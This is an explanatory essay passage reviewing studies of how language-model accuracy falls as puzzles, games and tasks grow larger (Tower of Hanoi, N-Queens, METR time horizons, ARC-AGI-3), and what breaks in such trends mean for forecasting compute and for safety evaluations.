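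*The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs but passed move 100 with ten. In single runs, chance could easily produce this difference, because with a constant error rate the standard deviation of the first mistake's position is about equal to its mean. If the positions are averages over 25 answers, chance is a less likely explanation, and the error rate was probably higher with twelve discs.

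*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle by keeping the number of discs at ten and asking only for the first c moves. It labels the discs in random order so that a model can't reproduce a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve the paper derives for an accumulation of small random errors. A longer answer is therefore enough to cause a collapse, even when the puzzle stays the same size.

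None of this explains why the models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles. A model that worked the same way at every size would need more tokens for a longer solution. The drop in reasoning length suggests that the models changed their approach, for example by no longer listing every move. That change could be a real break in behaviour even where the fall in accuracy is not.

### Short puzzles that fail early

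Compounding of rare errors can't account for the failures in River Crossing and Checker Jumping. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 crossings, and a model with 99% per-step accuracy would complete them 90% of the time. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour takes 24 moves, and the same model would complete them 79% of the time. For success to fall to 5%, per-step accuracy would have to be about 76% in River Crossing and 88% in Checker Jumping. Such low accuracy is consistent with the recorded errors, as Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth crossing.

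The models were therefore choosing bad moves, not just making an occasional error in a long list. Tower of Hanoi has a fixed rule for the next move, and a legal but wasteful move can always be undone. In Checker Jumping, no checker can move back, so one wrong choice can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may also be less familiar with River Crossing, because the web probably contains few worked examples with many pairs.

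These early failures are weak evidence of whether performance declines smoothly, because there are hardly any smaller sizes to compare them with. The only puzzle with fewer than three pairs has two, and the researchers' example of the answer format in the prompt happens to be a complete solution to it. With four or more pairs, the boat holds three people instead of two, so the puzzle changes in more than size.

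In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the boat and the number of pairs separately in river-crossing puzzles. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each puzzle. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across. It struggled with four and especially five pairs in a three-person boat, but with a four-person boat it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

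The last result is not very surprising, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which keeps every actor with their own agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they all repeat the same routine. Five pairs in a three-person boat need far fewer crossings but leave very little room for error. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and accuracy can fall and then rise as pairs are added, even if the model stays the same.

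### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known criticism is Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. It points out that the Apple team included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and marked the models as failing them. The current version of *The Illusion of Thinking* omits these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because most of the models had already failed at three pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with the two-person boat suggests that this limit was specific to the models they tested.

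Lawsen also argues that the longest Hanoi solutions don't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes 41,000 tokens for twelve discs and 82,000 for thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than twelve discs, but they point out that the models failed at seven or eight discs, where the list of moves takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short deliberately. In one informal replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

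Stopping early could explain the unfinished lists, and perhaps the drop in reasoning tokens, but not the many illegal moves the simulator recorded as early as move 40. Those errors are good evidence against the output limit as the main cause, but not against compounding, because a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will make its first mistake around move 100 whether the solution has 1,000 moves or 4,000.

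Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

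Both sides have a point, but the program task can't settle how performance depends on size, because the same few lines of code solve the puzzle with three discs or thirty. It does show that the models could state the method. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the prompt included the recursive Hanoi algorithm, and the models still failed at about the same size. The algorithm should have helped if they had failed because they didn't know the method, so the difficulty in Hanoi lay in carrying out the steps.

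Shojaee and colleagues repeated this test with Checker Jumping and again saw no improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was only to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends. The model still had to search for the solution, so the result doesn't show that it would fail to follow a known list of steps.

Lawsen's last objection concerns Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a valid solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large puzzles. The prompt printed in the paper's current version no longer asks for the shortest solution.

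### Playing one move at a time

Success in Hanoi still dropped at around eight discs when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues broke the puzzle into short requests, which should have helped if long answers caused the collapse. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten discs, asking for a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the resulting position. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory, they began to struggle at four discs. The copies seldom broke the rules, but they moved discs back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

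Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that kept track of the discs. Each model made one move at a time, and the program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Every legal position in the Tower of Hanoi can still lead to the goal, so a wrong move delayed the solution but didn't prevent it. If compounding errors had been the only cause of the collapse, it should have disappeared.

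The models failed with fewer discs when they responded to one position at a time than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops. At eight discs, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated a previous continuation about 40% of the time, even though it had the full history of moves. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution at once may let a model draw on complete solutions it saw in training, which is harder when it has to respond to each position in turn.

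Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so chance could have shifted the point of failure, and they connected only the ordinary versions of the two models to the program, not the reasoning versions. Still, their results and the stepwise test of Gemini together make it hard to attribute the whole collapse to the length of a single answer.

Other systems divide the work more strictly. In what *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition, the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the next position, so it no longer sees earlier mistakes and digressions. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called MAKER that combines many such small steps and can complete tasks of a million steps, about the length of a 20-disc Hanoi solution.

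Checking each step can greatly improve the chance of solving a puzzle. If a program asks the model for every move three times and takes the majority answer, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%, provided the errors are independent. The chance of solving eight discs then rises from 8% to 93%. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistake each time it sees the same position, as the loops suggest it sometimes does.

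### Eight queens and one missing column

Xu and colleagues report a much gentler decline in accuracy on the N-Queens problem, which asks for N queens on an N×N chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. They tested seven open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on boards from 4×4 to 12×12. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% on the smallest board to 79.4% on the largest. They fitted an exponential curve in which accuracy falls by about 2.7% per unit of board size, and took the gradual decline as a sign that the models can genuinely reason about the constraints.

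However, the task was much easier than the full puzzle. The model saw a board with all but one queen in place and only had to name the last queen's column. Since no two queens share a column, the answer is the one column that the other N − 1 queens leave free. A model can find it by looking for the missing number between 1 and N, without checking diagonals. The study therefore shows how well models spot a missing number in a list of up to twelve.

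The answer also has the same length on every board, so errors don't compound as the board grows. If a model had to place all N queens and got each one right as often as it did the final queen, its success rate would fall from 91% on 4×4 to about 35% on 8×8 and 6% on 12×12. The real puzzle would give different figures, because the first queens can go in several places. But the example shows how a decline of 2.7% per step could look like a collapse in a task that scores the whole solution.

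These accuracy figures also depend on a prompt that includes the rules, an instruction to check each column, and worked examples for 4×4 and 5×5 boards. The models averaged 90.0% over all sizes with this prompt and 37.4% with a plain instruction. The examples may favour the two smallest boards, which would make the decline in accuracy steeper.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile with the stated method. Xu and colleagues describe testing each combination of model and prompt on 200 puzzles, so overall accuracies should be multiples of 0.5%, but they report figures such as 83.8% and 88.2%. Two hundred puzzles across nine board sizes is also only about 22 per size, too few to produce the 97% they report for one model on the 5×5 board. Averaging over repeated answers could explain these figures, but the reported total of 2,800 trials doesn't include any repeats. The gradual trend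 may well be real, but the rate of 2.7% is uncertain.

### Following a game for several moves

Board games can also test how errors compound over several steps. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers. The models had to work out the position after one given move, or after a sequence of five from the start of the game, but did not have to play well. If every step were equally reliable and errors were independent, accuracy over five moves would be the one-move accuracy raised to the fifth power.

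| Model | Correct after one move | Predicted after five | Actual after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 80% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 41% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 34% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 0.3% | 13.3% |

The prediction is roughly right for the strongest model and much too low for the weakest. One likely reason is that the games differ in difficulty. If a model always gets some games right and always gets others wrong, its average accuracy after one move may be low, but it still gets the same games right after five moves.

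Both Gemini models' accuracy fell almost linearly over sequences of up to ten moves, with no sudden drop. Replacing the names in the rules with meaningless labels lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9 percentage points after one move and by 18 after ten, so modest losses at each step add up. These results concern longer sequences, not larger boards, and Świechowski and colleagues leave families of games with adjustable size to future work.

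### Where newer models fail

The original Hanoi experiments tested models from early 2025, so their results are now outdated. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with nine puzzles, including Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, and with newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They still found that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell rapidly, and often abruptly, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. The drop was often more than 50%.

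The paper's method for locating the collapse can't distinguish a break from a smooth decline, because it defines the threshold as the size where accuracy falls most steeply, and every declining curve has such a point. The paper also proposes that genuine reasoning should fade gradually while pattern matching should fail abruptly. But it notes that its own formula for how errors compound in Hanoi leads to a sharp collapse. A model that reasons the same way at every size and makes occasional slips would therefore fail the paper's test for genuine reasoning.

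*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds a much sharper drop when measuring how many repeated items a model can count exactly. In all 294 sets of measurements, accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that depended on the model, then fell from above 80% to below 20%, typically as the list grew by only a tenth of that length. If the model made errors at a constant rate per item, the list would have to become about seven times longer for accuracy to fall that far, so accumulated errors can't explain the drop.

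Strict scoring doesn't explain the drop either. If a model's counts followed a bell curve around the right answer, their typical error would have to grow about fivefold within that last tenth to produce it. This is the clearest break among these studies, because no one could predict it from the near-perfect scores on shorter lists.

The point at which counting breaks down depends on details unrelated to counting. One leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Across models, the limit varied by a factor of about a hundred. Among 77 models that can answer with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on increased token use by a median factor of 224 but left the median limit unchanged.

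Reasoning helps far more on another long task. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can use chains of stated equalities to work out which items belong together, with up to 144 items. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached error rates above 85% on the hardest mixtures, while the reasoning models stayed below 3.5%. DeepSeek-R1's errors rose slowly with the length of the chain, which the paper attributes to compounding. This R1 was an updated version from May 2025, not the one that failed nine-disc Hanoi.

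The newest models have also improved abruptly on puzzles of a fixed kind. In April 2026, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard sudokus, 200 puzzles of a sudoku variant called Snowflake, or 200 large mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, in under a minute, though the sudokus were much harder for them. The Snowflake puzzles came from different versions of the generator, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and they don't show how far any limit on size has moved.

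Nobody seems to have published Tower of Hanoi results by number of discs for the models of late 2026. The puzzle size at which models fail has clearly changed in some puzzles, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in River Crossing had already shown. Tests by Utsho and colleagues suggest that the models available at the time still failed once puzzles were large enough.

It may soon be hard to tell from the Tower of Hanoi whether errors still limit the size of puzzle a model can solve. A model that made one mistake in 100,000 moves would solve thirteen discs 92% of the time, and its list of moves would fill about 82,000 tokens. With an output limit of 100,000 tokens, it would run out of space at fourteen discs, before its errors became noticeable. Researchers could then find its error rate only by using longer tasks or by counting mistakes per move over many solutions.

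## What a break would mean for extrapolating from small tests

People planning a training run extrapolate from small tests to estimate how much compute a given level of performance will take. People judging safety do it to estimate what a system can do on problems larger than any in the test. A break in the trend would make both estimates wrong, and its direction would determine whether each was too high or too low.

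### Which way the error goes

In the table below, dangerous abilities include breaking into computer systems. Protective abilities are those that people rely on for safety, such as spotting sabotage in code written by another model.

| Break | Planning a training run | Judging a dangerous ability | Judging a protective ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward, on larger problems | Budgets too little compute | Overestimates the danger | Trusts a safeguard that fails |
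| Upward, on larger problems | Budgets too much, or drops a useful method | Misses the danger | Distrusts a safeguard that works |
| Upward, with more compute | Gives up too early | Misses the danger until the large model exists | Distrusts a safeguard that would work |
| Downward, with more compute | Pays for a larger model that performs worse | Overestimates the danger | Trusts a safeguard that gets worse |

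If performance breaks downward on larger problems, extrapolating from small tests could greatly underestimate the compute needed. Suppose perfect play on 7×7 Hex took a thousand times as much compute as on 6×6, instead of the sevenfold increase in the fitted law. A planner who allowed for a sevenfold increase would have 0.7% of the compute needed. If the slope stayed at 510 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the agent would end up about 1,100 points below perfect play.

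An upward break happens when a strategy helps only on large problems. The Reverse Hex solver is a small example. Four of its features did not shorten the search on 5×5 boards but did on 6×6, so a programmer who tested only on 5×5 would have had no reason to keep them. Similarly, a safety test on small computer networks would show no benefit from an attack technique that helps only on large ones.

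If performance changes abruptly as compute grows on a problem of fixed size, small training runs mislead. According to the Hex law, agents on a 9×9 board don't start to learn until training has used about 3.7 × 10¹² operations. Someone who had trained only on 9×9, with budgets up to 10¹², would see only random play and might reasonably abandon the project. Jones could anticipate when learning would start because he had also tested smaller boards. Small tests can also mislead in the other direction, as in Oware, where networks beyond a certain size played worse.

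Fogelson and colleagues point out that for some dangerous abilities, such as reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability, most of the harm becomes possible once a model reaches a certain level of skill, and further skill adds less. For these abilities, predicting when a model will reach that level matters most, and small models below it may give little warning.

### A forecast that goes wrong without a break

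A forecast can also be badly wrong when performance follows a smooth law all the way. Jones's main fit and his single-opponent fit describe the same Hex agents in the same form, but with different coefficients. In the single-opponent fit, the rating of an improving agent is

$$-590n + 600\log_{10} C - 4700$$

Setting this to zero, and doing the same with the main fit, gives the compute for perfect play:

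$$\log_{10} C_{\text{main}} = \frac{4400 + 430n}{510}, \qquad \log_{10} C_{\text{single}} = \frac{4700 + 590n}{600}$$

For n = 9, these are 8,270/510 = 16.2 and 10,010/600 = 16.7. For n = 19, they are 12,570/510 = 24.6 and 15,910/600 = 26.5.

| Board | Main fit | Single-opponent fit | Ratio, single-opponent to main |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ | 0.42 |
| 6×6 | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 1.1 |
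| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 |
| 13×13 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 11 |
| 19×19 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 74 |

On the boards that Jones measured, the two estimates never differ by more than a factor of about three. Subtracting one expression from the other shows why they separate:

$$\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{single}}}{C_{\text{main}}} \approx 0.140n - 0.794$$

Each added row multiplies the ratio by 10 to the power 0.140, or about 1.38. Ten rows multiply it by about 25, which turns a factor of 2.9 into 74. A small difference in slope that is hard to see within the data therefore largely determines the forecast well beyond it.

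For comparison, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on how much compute AI progress requires, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The main fit implies that perfect play on 19×19 Hex would take less than a quarter of that, and the single-opponent fit implies about 16 times as much. A company could decide for or against the project depending on which set of ratings its researchers used.

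If the company followed the main fit but the single-opponent fit was right, its agent would be about 1,120 Elo points short of perfect play. Its expected score against a perfect opponent would be 0.2% instead of the predicted 50%. Anyone who saw only that result would probably suspect a break between 9×9 and 19×19, although both fits are smooth.

Jones rounds the coefficients to the nearest 10 and the constants to the nearest 100, which could shift the main estimate for 19×19 by up to a factor of about three in either direction. That isn't enough to explain the gap between the two fits. Both fits rely on the same training runs, 64-node search and code, so the gap is probably smaller than the full uncertainty.

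A smooth trend can also mislead because it tracks the wrong quantity. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that measures how often a model misbehaves. More capable models can do more damage each time, so if ε is the rate of misbehaviour and the damage per incident grows by a factor r each year, expected harm after t years is proportional to

$$H = \varepsilon r^t$$

If the incident rate halves each year while the damage per incident triples, the benchmark score improves steadily, but expected harm grows by 50% a year.

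### Forecasting large language models

OpenAI gave the best-known early demonstration that small training runs can predict a large one. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final prediction error on a body of internal code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where b is negative and c is the error that remains however much compute goes into training. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it proved accurate.

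The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would write a working program for problems in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. The models behind this forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted law was

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where the average is over problems. Fogelson and colleagues derive a curve of the same shape for a single type of question by assuming that a model gets each token right independently. With the exponent they take from a well-known scaling law called Chinchilla, it takes about 90 times as much compute to halve the left-hand side. A model that passes 10% of the time would then pass 32% of the time with 90 times the compute, and 56% with another 90 times. The improvement is large but contains no surprise for anyone who knows the curve.

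OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published its forecast for one group of 23 problems. That forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so this method can't use problems that small models never solve, and those are the problems where a new ability would be most visible.

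The report also includes a case where extrapolation failed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Performance had been falling as models got larger, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Researchers still disagree about how well such forecasts work for particular abilities. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks changes predictably with training compute, and extends this relationship to different ratios of training data to model size. This is encouraging for planners, who mostly care about such benchmarks, not a model's prediction error itself.

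*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of task-specific scaling laws extrapolate reliably. It also cites 2023 work by Liu and colleagues showing that models with nearly the same prediction error can differ substantially on practical tasks. A forecast that uses compute to estimate prediction error, and then uses that error to estimate accuracy, can therefore fail at the second step even if the first is exactly right.

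*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas can describe every task, because accuracy rises steadily on some, levels off on others and falls on a few. It presents a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and its errors on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

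That is a substantial improvement, but a low average error doesn't rule out a large miss. If the forecasts were off by 1.5 points on 65 tasks and by 34 points on one other, the average error would still be 1.99 points. A planner might accept that, but a safety evaluator would need to know whether the task with the large miss involved a dangerous ability.

### Task length as problem size

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the length of a task as a measure of its size. Skilled people complete the tasks, most of which involve software, and METR takes their time as the length of the task. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

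$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one-half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies that β is close to 1.

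With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 10 minutes. It would also complete 10% of tasks that take a person 144 hours. A company that wants to leave the model unsupervised needs high reliability, so the 50% figure overstates how useful the model would be to it. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success may need much less reliability. At 10% per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, so the 50% figure understates what the model can do for an attacker.

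Compounding errors, as in the Tower of Hanoi, would also make success fall with task length. In the version that Fogelson and colleagues describe, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the longest task with success rate q has

$$n = \frac{\log q}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\log q}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. With a 1% error rate, this gives 69 steps at 50% and 22 steps at 80%. The ratio between them is about 3.1 whatever the error rate, somewhat below the ratio of about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its success therefore declined more gradually with length than constant errors would predict, perhaps because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty.

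The logistic curve is smooth by assumption, so it would show a gradual decline even if a model failed suddenly on tasks longer than 20 hours. METR could detect such a failure only with enough tasks of that length. Long tasks also differ from short ones in more than length, since a two-day programming project may involve design decisions that a ten-minute bug fix does not.

METR's 2026 tasks are now too short for the strongest models. In May, METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. Estimating that length requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it, and the suite has few longer than 16 hours.

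Shorter tasks can't make up for a shortage of long ones. With β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80% of four-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes 89%. With 20 such tasks, chance alone gives the success rate a standard error of about nine percentage points, as large as the difference between the two models. Horizon estimates also depend on the fitting method. In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

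Forecasting future horizons also requires extrapolating from one model release to the next. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is 10 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. As in the 19×19 example, both trends are smooth, and the forecasts differ because they use different data.

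### A rapid rise on interactive games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and complete a series of levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, scored 0.37%. After a revision in April, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 0.5%.

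Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.

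The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months doesn't show how performance depends on problem size, because the games stayed the same while the models changed. It doesn't show how performance depends on compute either, because successive models also differ in training methods and data, and they come from competing companies that don't publish the details. The scores can't show a break, because there is no fitted law to compare them with.

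The scoring also makes steady improvement look sudden. On each level, an agent that finishes receives

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. At the release, ARC Prize planned to stop agents after five times the human number of actions. Under that limit, an agent that needed eight times as many actions as the human would score zero. If three successive releases then halved the number of actions, the scores would be 6%, 25% and 100%. Each release improves by the same factor, but the last adds 75 points and the one before it 19.

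Some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of test. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what was in the training data.

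The harness matters even more. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At medium effort, changing the harness added 60 percentage points on the same day, about as much as the six months of releases had. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the official 7.8%, nearly a fivefold difference. OpenAI's title mentions only a threefold one, so the two figures may not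 cover the same games.

A restrictive harness, like an unseen upward break, leads safety evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. The model shows little ability in the test, and then a user with better software gets much more from the same model.

Newer results have nearly saturated the benchmark. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* combines results from both harnesses, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto remarked that extending the line on the chart would put ARC-AGI-3 at saturation by the end of the year. That crude forecast was largely accurate, which is some evidence that the later part of the rise was predictable. The rise would have been much harder to predict from the March scores, which were below 1%.

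The same listing shows that an easy test can hide a large difference between models. Inkling 2 Small and GPT-6.2 score 96.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older and simpler benchmark, but 2.55% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Perfect scores on small Hex boards can also hide how much ability an agent has beyond what those boards require.

### The case for relying on small experiments

People who favour small-scale study can point to a good record. Laws fitted on small Hex boards predicted performance on larger ones, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's prediction error from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute. *The Scaling Paradox* criticises how much compute progress requires but accepts that the scaling laws have been impressively smooth and long-lasting. Under the best-known law, halving prediction error takes about a million times as much compute, but a planner can work that out in advance.

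Small experiments also allow better science, because researchers can repeat them with different seeds, change one setting at a time and measure against perfect play. None of this is practical with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Jones hoped that the Hex result, if it proved general, would let researchers contribute to understanding problems far too large for them to study directly. If the largest companies were the only ones able to produce relevant evidence, nobody else could check their claims.

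Someone has to decide whether to start the large run, even if they don't extrapolate from small tests. Without a fitted law, they would have to rely on intuition, whose errors are harder to measure than the law's.

The natural precaution is to extrapolate in short steps. Someone planning for 19×19 Hex could first train on 11×11, test against a substitute for a perfect opponent, and see which of the two fits is closer to the result before going on to 13×13. They should give each forecast as a range that covers several reasonable fits.

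### The case that small experiments can miss what matters

The strongest objection to extrapolating from small tests is that a small problem may lack features that matter in larger ones. For example, testing an agent on 3×3 Hex can't show how it will handle a pattern that needs five rows. Fitting a better curve to the results doesn't help, because they contain no information about that pattern.

Success on an average measure also doesn't guarantee success on the ability in question. The Nim agents' ratings rose while they still misjudged many positions, and the trend on Hindsight Neglect reversed with GPT-4 even though the model's overall prediction error was predictable. *The Scaling Paradox* says that real-world effects may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, so a modest, well-predicted gain could have large consequences.

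The essay also suggests that someone might discover a more efficient way of learning. If it were applied in data centres built for current methods, ability could jump, and small runs with the old method would not have predicted it. The jump would come from a change of method rather than a break in an existing law, but it would surprise a forecaster just as much.

Finally, some forecasting errors are more serious than others. A planner who plans for too little compute can often continue training, but someone who wrongly declares a system safe may find out only after it has done harm. The 74-fold disagreement over 19×19 Hex is about as large as the increase in compute from one generation of GPT models to the next, since *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as their predecessor. To allow for an error that large, an evaluator would have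 to take precautions against a dangerous ability roughly one generation earlier than the central forecast for its arrival.

On this view, developers can use small tests to decide what to look for, but they also need to test the large system directly. They should do so during training as well as at the end, using the largest problems whose answers they can check. When testing for dangerous abilities, they should give the model the best available harness and many attempts. When testing protective abilities, they should look for the conditions in which they fail. A low score should reassure developers only if the test would have detected the ability.

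The reassurance is also temporary. Fogelson and colleagues argue that as hardware and algorithms improve, developers with fixed budgets will eventually reach any fixed threshold that only the leading companies can reach today. Evaluators therefore need to repeat their tests on cheaper models too, even if nobody trains a larger one.

These precautions take time and money, and a planner who only needs to choose between two training methods doesn't need all of them. A small experiment may be enough for that choice even if its forecasts are off by a factor of three, as long as the factor is about the same for both methods. But a forecast with that much error would be poor grounds for deciding that a system can't do something dangerous.
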